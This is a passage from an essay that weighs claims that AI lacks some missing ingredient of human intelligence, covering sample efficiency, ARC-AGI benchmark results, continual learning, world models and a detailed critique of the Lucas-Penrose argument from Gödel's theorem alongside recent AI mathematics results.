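The easiest candidate to measure is sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the comparison to adults in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while companies train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even 20 trillion is 100,000 times the adult's total.

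Patel suspects that companies have done little to close this gap and have instead masked it with more and better data. For each skill they want a model to have, they pay hundreds of experts, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, to write examples.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. People start any new task with what they have gained from evolution and years of experience, while a network often starts from nothing. The essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that its objects, ladders and platforms no longer looked familiar. People took more than twenty minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with under two minutes for the original.

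Children take in sights, sounds and touch as well as words. If all of this counted as tokens, a child's total might match or exceed a leading model's training text. Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf get far less of this input but are just as intelligent.

Another possible explanation is size, because larger networks need less data and the brain has more synapses than any network has parameters. A formula from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much size could explain:

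L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides computation optimally between size and data, the error due to limited size (the middle term) is about 0.8 times the error due to limited data (the last term). An infinitely large network would have no middle term, so its last term could be 1.8 times as large for the same total error. With β at about 0.28, it would need about one-eighth as much data, since 1.8^(1/0.28) is about 8. Patel rounds this factor to 10. The saving would be larger for the many commercial models that are smaller than the formula's optimum. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near brain size, but size alone seems unable to explain a factor of 100,000.

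Some programs also get more from each experience by building a model of their surroundings and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2 learned a set of Atari games this way and beat the human benchmark on average after about two hours of play, though it did badly at games that require long exploration. Byrnes objects that practice inside a model still counts as practice. In his reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he also proposes a fairer comparison, in which a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books, then get 30 hours in a car. He thinks no known program would learn to drive. The answer he received gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could do it with about two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has tried.

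*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably at grammar but less well at word meaning and knowledge of the world, which suggests that the remaining gap lies in those two areas. One proposal for doing better, from *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, is to train extremely large networks in very big steps on small, varied and carefully filtered data. This may not work, but an undiscovered ingredient could turn out to be a method like this, and this one could run on ordinary hardware.

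Human-level AI might not need to learn from as few examples as people do. Patel points out that nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer, but a company can pay to train a model that way once and then use it in billions of sessions. The inefficiency matters for tasks that nobody could prepare the model for, such as learning how a particular firm works or entering a field with almost no literature.

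### ARC-AGI, a test for the missing ability

The AI researcher François Chollet built a test around this kind of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy it with data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = (skill reached × novelty of the tasks) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

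By this measure, a program that needs a million games to reach a given standard at chess is less intelligent than a person who needs a thousand.

His test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green outlines on a black background. In the second, the black cells inside every closed outline have turned yellow, while outlines with a gap stay empty. Most people see the rule quickly without being taught it.

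| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | low single digits | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first version supports the sceptics' premise. Language models grew enormously after 2019 but still did badly on it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that even the latest models do badly on it when they can't reason before answering. Reasoning models solved most of the puzzles. So there was a missing ingredient that scale alone had not supplied, and researchers found it about five years after the test appeared. This is the kind of discovery sceptics are waiting for, though we can't tell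 from one case how long the next will take.

High scores on the first two versions may overstate how well systems handle new problems. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check its own solutions and train on millions of them. The foundation believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning that used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

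The third version replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives a system's score for a level as (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the system takes. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Systems could therefore have finished more than one level in a hundred and still received the launch scores of under 1%.

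Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses it when it gets long. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

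Much of the difference between Astra's scores comes from memory. It scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet thinks a true AGI should need no special handling, because ordinary people can do new tasks without it. But people playing the games also remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, so in this respect the higher score may be the fairer comparison. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with what its harness adds to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

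In one run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, but this prediction failed within six months.

### What a fallen benchmark shows

A system that fails a test any AGI would pass is not yet AGI, but one that passes may still lack something else. ARC Prize accordingly does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life.

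The score also leaves out part of Chollet's definition. It counts actions within a game but not the experience a model gained in training, which is in the denominator of his formula. Astra may have needed far more of this experience than any human player. A system can also match people's efficiency without having learned the same ideas, as *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns.

Even so, anyone who argued in March 2026 that machines could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar game as quickly as people needs a new argument. Astra's results also suggest that a model can need vast amounts of data in training and then learn quickly once trained. Models beat three versions of the test in about five years, eleven months and six months. The shrinking intervals partly reflect developers' efforts to reach a known target, but we would not expect them if the missing abilities took centuries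 to find.

### Learning continually after training

Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends. The model can still use what it reads during a task, but it loses this information when the session closes unless other software saves notes. A human employee, by contrast, keeps getting better at a job for months. Because GPT-5 doesn't retain what it reads from one session to the next, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a score of zero for storing new memories.

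Patel considers this the main obstacle to AGI. In a 2025 essay, he compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, but networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first skill while learning the second. Using larger networks and mixing old material with new both reduce this forgetting, but no leading company is known to sell a model that learns from months of work as a person does.

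Saved notes and longer inputs may make this less important. Astra's higher ARC score shows how much a model can improve with better memory, even if its parameters don't change. The games are short, though, while a job lasts for years. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that a fuller solution would compress recent experience into the parameters and let the model practise on it, which would take a lot of computation. Burnell and colleagues list learning among the abilities for which good tests are scarce, so progress could be hard to see. Patel thinks an essential ability is missing, but in 2025 he still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as people do.

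### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks language models are a dead end because they learn from text. He wants systems to have a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change. A cat has one good enough to plan a jump. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training networks on video to predict the important features of what comes next, while ignoring details such as the movement of each leaf. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company that pursues this approach.

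LeCun supports his view by calculating that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, based on 16,000 waking hours and roughly 2 million bytes per second through the optic nerves. A large language model trains on a comparable amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information. The intelligence of people born blind also counts against this argument, although they still learn by moving and touching things.

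He has also argued that models which produce one word at a time must go wrong over long answers. If each word has a chance e of being an irreparable mistake, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on models being unable to recover from mistakes. Reasoning models often notice errors and go back, which may be part of why time horizons have kept growing.

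Robots are better evidence for LeCun. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while Patel notes that millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to make robots good at complex, open-ended work. But robotics matters less here because human-level AI needs to do cognitive work, not physical work such as plumbing. LeCun's approach has also made progress. In 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2, which is built on it, learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not encountered. The language model Astra, meanwhile, wrote out working models of ARC's games, including where each object was and what would move it. These games are far simpler than a kitchen, but the result weakens the claim that language models can't have such models at all.

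LeCun doesn't expect a wait of centuries. In 2024 he said that getting his programme to work would take years, if not a decade.

### Reasoning outside familiar cases

The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a related criticism since the 1990s. He thinks neural networks learn patterns that hold near their training examples, whereas people learn rules that apply to anything. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a network trained to copy binary numbers, but trained on even numbers only, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it returned 1110. A person shown the same examples would probably have guessed that the task was to copy.

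Marcus found support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs and failed completely with more, even when given the method. Critics replied that a ten-disc puzzle takes 1,023 moves, that the solutions to much larger puzzles would exceed the permitted answer length, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of discs. So the experiment showed that the models, like people, were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure by hand, not that they had failed to grasp the rule.

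*ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, makes a stronger version of the criticism. It says that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and the field has an exact way to check answers. Human reasoning depends less on either. This fits METR's finding that AI systems did badly at judging philosophical arguments and designing useful tests. Six months after the foundation's paper, Astra did very well at games designed to need almost no prior knowledge, but those games still have a clear way to win.

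Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbols, the explicit variables and rules of ordinary programming. Developers have partly done this by letting models write and run code. In a separate test that allowed this, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Marcus could reasonably claim this as support for his theory, but it would then also be evidence that the missing ingredient is easy to add, because the network learned to use programming languages that already existed.

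### New explanations

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks the gap is much deeper. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that AGI must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thinks nobody can program it until philosophers or scientists understand how people create new explanations.

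Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that knowledge comes from extending patterns in past observations. For thousands of days, every calendar he saw gave a year beginning with 19, but he was not surprised when this changed to 20 in 2000, because he understood how calendars work. On this view, people guess at explanations and then criticise them, and more data will not give that ability to a machine that can only find patterns.

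The calendar is a poor example of something machines can't do, since any language model can explain it. A better test is whether a machine can produce an explanation that nobody has had before. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a system that found a new result in quantum physics in 2025, but says machines are still far from making innovations that overturn a field's basic assumptions. On a much smaller scale, Astra formed rules for unfamiliar games and checked them against what happened, which looks rather like guessing and criticising. Deutsch could reply that the game designers had limited the possible explanations in advance.

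His claim is difficult to test because he rejects purely behavioural tests of general intelligence. But the date of human-level AI depends only on how well machines perform, not on whether they produce explanations in Popper's way. Most people, even capable ones, never produce a fundamentally new theory, so a machine could match them at nearly all cognitive tasks without being able to produce one.

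Deutsch does not give a date. He thinks it plausible that only one idea is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes believes that present systems lack an ingredient of human thought, and he expects human-level AI to arrive very suddenly. In 2025 he argued that language models will never be able to do what groups of people do without outside help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that developers are compensating with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

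His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks all the units use roughly the same learning method, because people have mastered farming, physics and rocketry with one brain design that didn't evolve specially for any of them. Nobody knows what the method is. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories, but none has led to a program that does what a cortex does.

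Byrnes expects extremely fast progress once somebody finds the method. He guesses that training a human-level system would take about as much hardware as a single gaming computer has, and that going from a system nobody finds impressive to one far beyond human ability would take two years at most. Before the method is found, measured progress in language models would give no warning. He has said that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, while stressing that nobody knows.

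One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as putting wheels on suitcases did. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes his hardware estimate. It surveys what makes people efficient learners, such as rich prior knowledge and mental rehearsal, and finds mostly methods that need more computation. It estimates that training would require at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer chip. Human-level AI would then arrive less suddenly but hardly any later, because a large company can easily afford a thousand such chips.

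Byrnes also responds to neuroscientists who think that understanding the brain will take centuries. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he agrees that explaining every cell will take that long. After decades of work, researchers still can't fully explain a circuit of some thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach. But he argues that building a machine requires understanding only the useful part of how the brain works, which he guessed might take a few decades. He admits that this is a gut feeling and that many people who know more disagree.

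### How large the ingredient could be

Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The parameters of a leading AI model take up terabytes, more than a thousand times as much. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network. It could contain a way of learning and a set of instincts, but these would have to fit in 750 megabytes along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

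This is a good argument that the ingredient is small, but a small thing can still be hard to find. A random 30-character password takes up only 30 bytes, yet no computer will ever guess it. Small things can also be hard to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates, which worked by exploiting electrical quirks of the particular chip. Genes likewise work only inside a living cell and a growing body, which supply part of what the genome leaves out.

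The chimpanzee argument is meant to narrow the limit further. The human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago. Researchers who published the chimpanzee genome in 2005 counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the species. Roughly half arose on the human side, and most of those probably have no effect. A complete list of the human changes would fit in a few tens of megabytes. Since humans do science and chimpanzees don't, Deutsch argues that the secret of explanation must lie in those few differences.

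The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the difference in ability might come mostly from having more of the same kind of brain tissue rather than from a new way of thinking. Language then let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Our species existed for hundreds of thousands of years before it had anything like modern science, which suggests that much of what people can do now depends on accumulated knowledge. Developers can supply both size and knowledge by building larger networks and training them on what people have written.

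The argument is also only about the gap between apes and humans, while the sceptics ask about the gap between machines and humans. The comparison with chimpanzees is relevant if machines lack the ability to explain, as Deutsch thinks, but not if they lack the world model LeCun describes. Chimpanzees and cats have that too, and it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

### A few insights or many small steps

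Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate about sudden progress centered on how many insights are still missing. Yudkowsky thought a few deep ones might be enough. Hanson agreed that if only one or two were needed, a small team might find them and leap ahead, but he saw no reason to think AI would differ from other technologies, which mostly improve in small steps. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes him challenging the other side to collect data on software innovations and show that AI advances in larger steps. He also conceded that both views were hard to disprove.

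Recent results give some support to each view. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, which ARC Prize calls a step change. On the broader Epoch index, the same two models are four points apart, or about three and a half months of normal progress. A single ability can appear suddenly while general ability improves steadily, as one would expect if many separate advances each made a different ability possible.

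Hanson's view can imply that human-level AI is centuries away. In 2012 he reported asking about a dozen AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human level, and few had noticed any acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. This is one of the few estimates of centuries that uses any evidence about AI itself. But it relies on a dozen impressions from before neural networks transformed the field, and it assumes that the pace will stay the same. If progress is the sum of many small steps, its speed matters more than any single missing idea, and measurements since 2019 show much faster progress than those researchers remembered.

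## Testing the argument from Gödel's theorem

Research on computers could never supply a non-computable ingredient of human thought, though it might one day supply any of the missing abilities considered so far. The best-known argument that human thought has such an ingredient starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The argument's defenders claim that mathematicians can recognise truths that no machine could establish.

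### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine could list every provable statement. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proving that something holds for all of them.

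Gödel's first theorem applies to every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic. For each one there is a true statement about whole numbers, called the Gödel sentence of F or G(F), that F cannot prove. Gödel found it by constructing a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement is not provable in F":

1. Give every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking whether one number is the code of a proof of the formula with another code is then a calculation, which arithmetic can express.
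2. Some formulas have a blank for a number, such as "__ is even". Let diag(n) be the code of the sentence you get by taking the formula with code n and writing n in its blank.
3. Take the formula "no number is the code of a proof in F of the sentence with code diag(__)". This formula has a code too. Call it m, and write m in the blank. The result is G(F). It is about the sentence with code diag(m), and by the definition of diag that sentence is G(F) itself.

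If F could prove G(F), some number would encode the proof. F could confirm this by calculation, and so would also prove the negation of G(F). A consistent system cannot prove both. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

Peano arithmetic is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G(F), which is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

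A statement that cannot be proved in one system can be easy to prove in another. A program that uses the axioms of set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and therefore that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true. Set theory has its own Gödel sentence, which a still stronger system can prove, and so on.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind:

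1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the provable statements of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, so the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

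Lucas points out that adding G(F) to the machine's axioms doesn't defeat his argument, because this produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to add each new Gödel sentence automatically doesn't help either, because the machine would still be following a definite rule, and Gödel's method works on that rule too.

Alan Turing had already considered an argument of this kind in 1950. He called outdoing a single machine a "petty triumph", since some other machine could give the right answer and nobody could defeat all machines at once. Lucas answered that he wasn't trying to show that minds are superior. If each machine fails at one thing that a mind can do, no machine is the same as a mind, however trivial the failure. This answer is fair if people really can see the truth of every machine's Gödel sentence. Turing's other reply casts doubt on that. He noted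 that people make mistakes, so there is no reason to require an intelligent machine to be infallible.

### Whether people can know that F is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows that G(F) is true if F is consistent. A machine can prove this too. In 2013 the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson used a proof-checking program to verify full proofs of both of Gödel's theorems. Around 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that to go further than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent.

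Lucas had seen the difficulty and admitted that nobody could give an absolute proof of consistency. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective he first gave as a talk in 1990, puts the burden on whoever proposes the machine. We can ask that person whether the machine would assert its own Gödel sentence. If it would, its system is inconsistent. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, and no sane person asserts everything. If it would not, the system can't prove at least one statement, so it must be consistent, and we can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true.

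But in this answer, the person gets the decisive information from somebody else. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a machine could also learn from an outside source, without contradiction, that its system is consistent. It could then draw the same conclusion as the person. Someone can also believe that the mind is equivalent to some machine without knowing which one, and so be unable to answer Lucas's question.

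People also can't always work out whether a system is consistent. The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers. If we add it to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, the result is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could therefore settle the hypothesis. We could imagine an idealised person with this ability, but no program has it, so anyone who assumes that people have it is already assuming the conclusion.

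In *Can computers become conscious?*, his 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson describes how he judges whether axioms are consistent. He is very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him, and he has no idea about some of the strongest axioms that set theorists have proposed. He relies on trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a program from doing the same.

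Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. In the late nineteenth century they reasoned about sets using principles that seemed obvious, until Bertrand Russell and others derived contradictions from them. Lucas mentions this episode and replies that people are determined to remove any inconsistency they find. That is true, but people can be willing to correct their mistakes without knowing whether any remain.

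Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas thought this implausible because human contradictions are slips, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He was right about programs that derive every logical consequence of their axioms, but a language model doesn't derive its answers from a list of axioms, so it may contradict itself without going on to assert that 0 = 1. The computer still does the model's arithmetic correctly, so a machine can follow its rules perfectly and contradict itself.

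### Penrose's first argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Where Lucas relied on the mechanist to vouch for the machine, Penrose argued that mathematicians could recognise the soundness of their own methods:

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following an algorithm, which is equivalent to a formal system F.
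2. Mathematicians don't rely on obscure rules that they can't understand. They accept a proof only if they can see that each step is valid.
3. If someone showed them F, they could therefore see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, and so that F was sound.
4. They would then know that G(F) was true, which F cannot prove.
5. So F does not capture everything that mathematicians can do.

Chalmers agrees that if people's reasoning is a sound formal system F, they can't establish by reasoning alone that F is sound. But he sees no reason to think they could establish this if someone showed them F. The rules for writing a proof are simple, but F has to capture whatever leads a mathematician to accept a statement, so it might be a simulation of the whole brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the program. Nobody could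 then see that the rules were valid by looking at them, just as nobody can tell whether an AI model's answers are true by reading its parameters. A brain could follow rules like these and still produce proofs whose steps are all easy to check.

The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman, an unusually sympathetic critic, thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer. But he wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that Penrose's case did nothing to strengthen this view. He also found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections, and both men agreed that the errors did not affect the main argument.

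Feferman's more important objection was to Penrose's view that people come to trust a system by grasping the mathematical objects it describes and seeing that its axioms are true of them. Feferman replied that logicians can often do without this. They prove that one system is consistent if another is, which is progress when there are better reasons to trust the other one. A machine can carry out such proofs.

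### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. Both may be true.

Suppose that everything an ideal human mind could prove is true, and that some formal system F proves exactly the same statements. G(F) is true, but F cannot prove it. The mind therefore can't prove G(F) either, so no human proof will ever settle whether it is true. Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses any machine and hoped that somebody would prove it one day, but he did not claim to have done so.

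Koellner examines how much more anyone could prove. He uses axioms, building on work by the logician William Reinhardt, that describe an ideal mathematician who knows every logical truth, draws every consequence of what she knows, is never wrong, and knows that she knows what she knows. No real person is like this, but Koellner grants these powers to give Lucas and Penrose the best chance of reaching their conclusion.

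Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from the axioms. Reinhardt and another logician, Timothy Carlson, worked out which claims about machines are compatible with them:

| Claim about the ideal mathematician | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine can prove exactly what she can | Yes |
| She knows that some machine can prove exactly what she can | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that she knows can prove exactly what she can | No |

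The last two claims are easy to confuse. You can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. In the same way, the ideal mathematician could know that she was equivalent to some machine but could never know which one.

So nobody can use these axioms to prove that the mind is not a machine. A successful argument would need further assumptions, and Koellner finds none in what Lucas wrote or in Penrose's first argument.

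### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most of its reviewers overlooked. A mathematician supposes that she is the system F, meaning that F contains every method of proof available to her. She doesn't have to inspect F to see whether it is sound. In her words, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
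3. Let F′ be the system F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F contains all my methods, so F can show this too. F′ also has the axiom "I am F", so it can prove G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

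Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the earlier ones, but that its weak point is the mathematician's certainty that her own methods are sound. He shows that such certainty leads to a contradiction even if she is not a machine.

Suppose a thinker can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and recognise what she is certain of. Using Gödel's method, we can construct a sentence S that amounts to "I am not certain of S". If she were certain of S, she would be certain both that she was certain of it and that she was not, so she would be inconsistent. She can follow this reasoning herself, so if she is certain that she is consistent, she must conclude that she isn't certain of S. But that conclusion is S, so she is now certain of S and therefore inconsistent.

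This reasoning doesn't involve computers, so Chalmers argues that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for his contradiction. The mathematician can still suppose that she is a formal system, but she should give up her complete certainty that she is sound, even though her methods may in fact be sound.

Penrose replied that Chalmers had allowed the thinker to be certain of too many kinds of statement. Penrose would limit her to statements that a particular program never halts. A thinker who judged only these statements, and always correctly, could trust herself without contradiction, because S would not be one of them. Penrose gave an example of such a thinker, though it was not a computer.

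The restriction blocks Chalmers's contradiction, but it also seems to weaken Penrose's argument. To trust F′, the mathematician must trust what F proves about statements such as "if I am F, then this program never halts". These statements are partly about herself, so the restriction excludes them.

Later work in logic also counts against Penrose's argument. The argument applies truth to statements about truth and provability, which risks paradoxes like "this sentence is false". In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) sets out a system that handles such statements safely and shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. The system can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. It also describes a theory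 in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by exploiting an odd feature that makes the result implausible.

Lucas's critics disagree widely about where he went wrong, and he took some encouragement from this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* lists critics who object to his idealised picture of minds and machines, and others who find different faults. But an argument needs all of its premises to be true, so critics who reject different ones can all be right.

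### What AI mathematics can test

Penrose's claim is about what an ideal mathematician could do in principle, so no list of theorems that people or machines have proved can settle it. AI results are relevant to a simpler claim that often goes with the argument, that machines can't do original mathematics because they lack understanding. Feferman agreed with Penrose on the simpler claim, though he rejected the argument from Gödel.

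The clearest measurements come from FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems published by Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch now considers the tier too easy to be useful. A computer checks the answers, so nobody has to trust the developers' claims about them, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the system had a valid proof. A revision in June 2026 also had to deal with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

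Research results are a better test of originality but harder to verify. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI has reported a disproof, which would require arrangements of points in which the number grows faster than he conjectured. Mathematicians can check such a construction line by line, and whether the result is accepted depends on their verdict rather than OpenAI's announcement.

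In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. For these, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. TNW reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that OpenAI warns the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The number of established theorems may therefore be lower than 722.

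Even on a cautious reading, these results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't do difficult mathematics. Feferman wrote that mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of rough-and-ready reasoning, insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules. Searching blindly through every possible proof would be hopeless. Machines now find proofs that blind search could not, so either they have something that serves the same purpose as insight, or finding these proofs doesn't require insight.

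The Lean proofs also show that ordinary mathematics has little to do with Gödel sentences. Any theorem that Lean accepts is provable in a fixed formal system, whether a person or a machine found the proof. Feferman notes that logicians can formalise most everyday mathematics, and apparently all the mathematics scientists use, in relatively weak systems. The hard part of a mathematician's job is finding proofs within such systems, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from doing that.

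A defender of Penrose can still point to the choice of new axioms. No single system of axioms is enough for all of mathematics, so people must sometimes decide whether to trust a stronger one. Gödel thought the mind's ability to find new axioms went beyond any machine's. The AI results above don't test this, and METR's finding that AI systems are poor judges of philosophical arguments gives some reason to expect them to be bad at choosing axioms. But the human record is modest too. In the 1930s Gödel himself doubted whether the accepted axioms of set theory had a satisfactory justification, and experts still disagree about the stronger ones. If present systems do lack this kind of judgment, the missing ingredient could equally well be something a computer could have but nobody has discovered yet.

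### Later versions of the claim

In a 2016 debate with Aaronson, Penrose suggested setting Gödel's theorem aside and considering evolution. He argued that natural selection could not have given our ancestors an algorithm for producing mathematical truths, because it would not have helped them escape from sabre-toothed tigers. He concluded that it must have given them a general capacity for understanding, which he believes no algorithm can provide.

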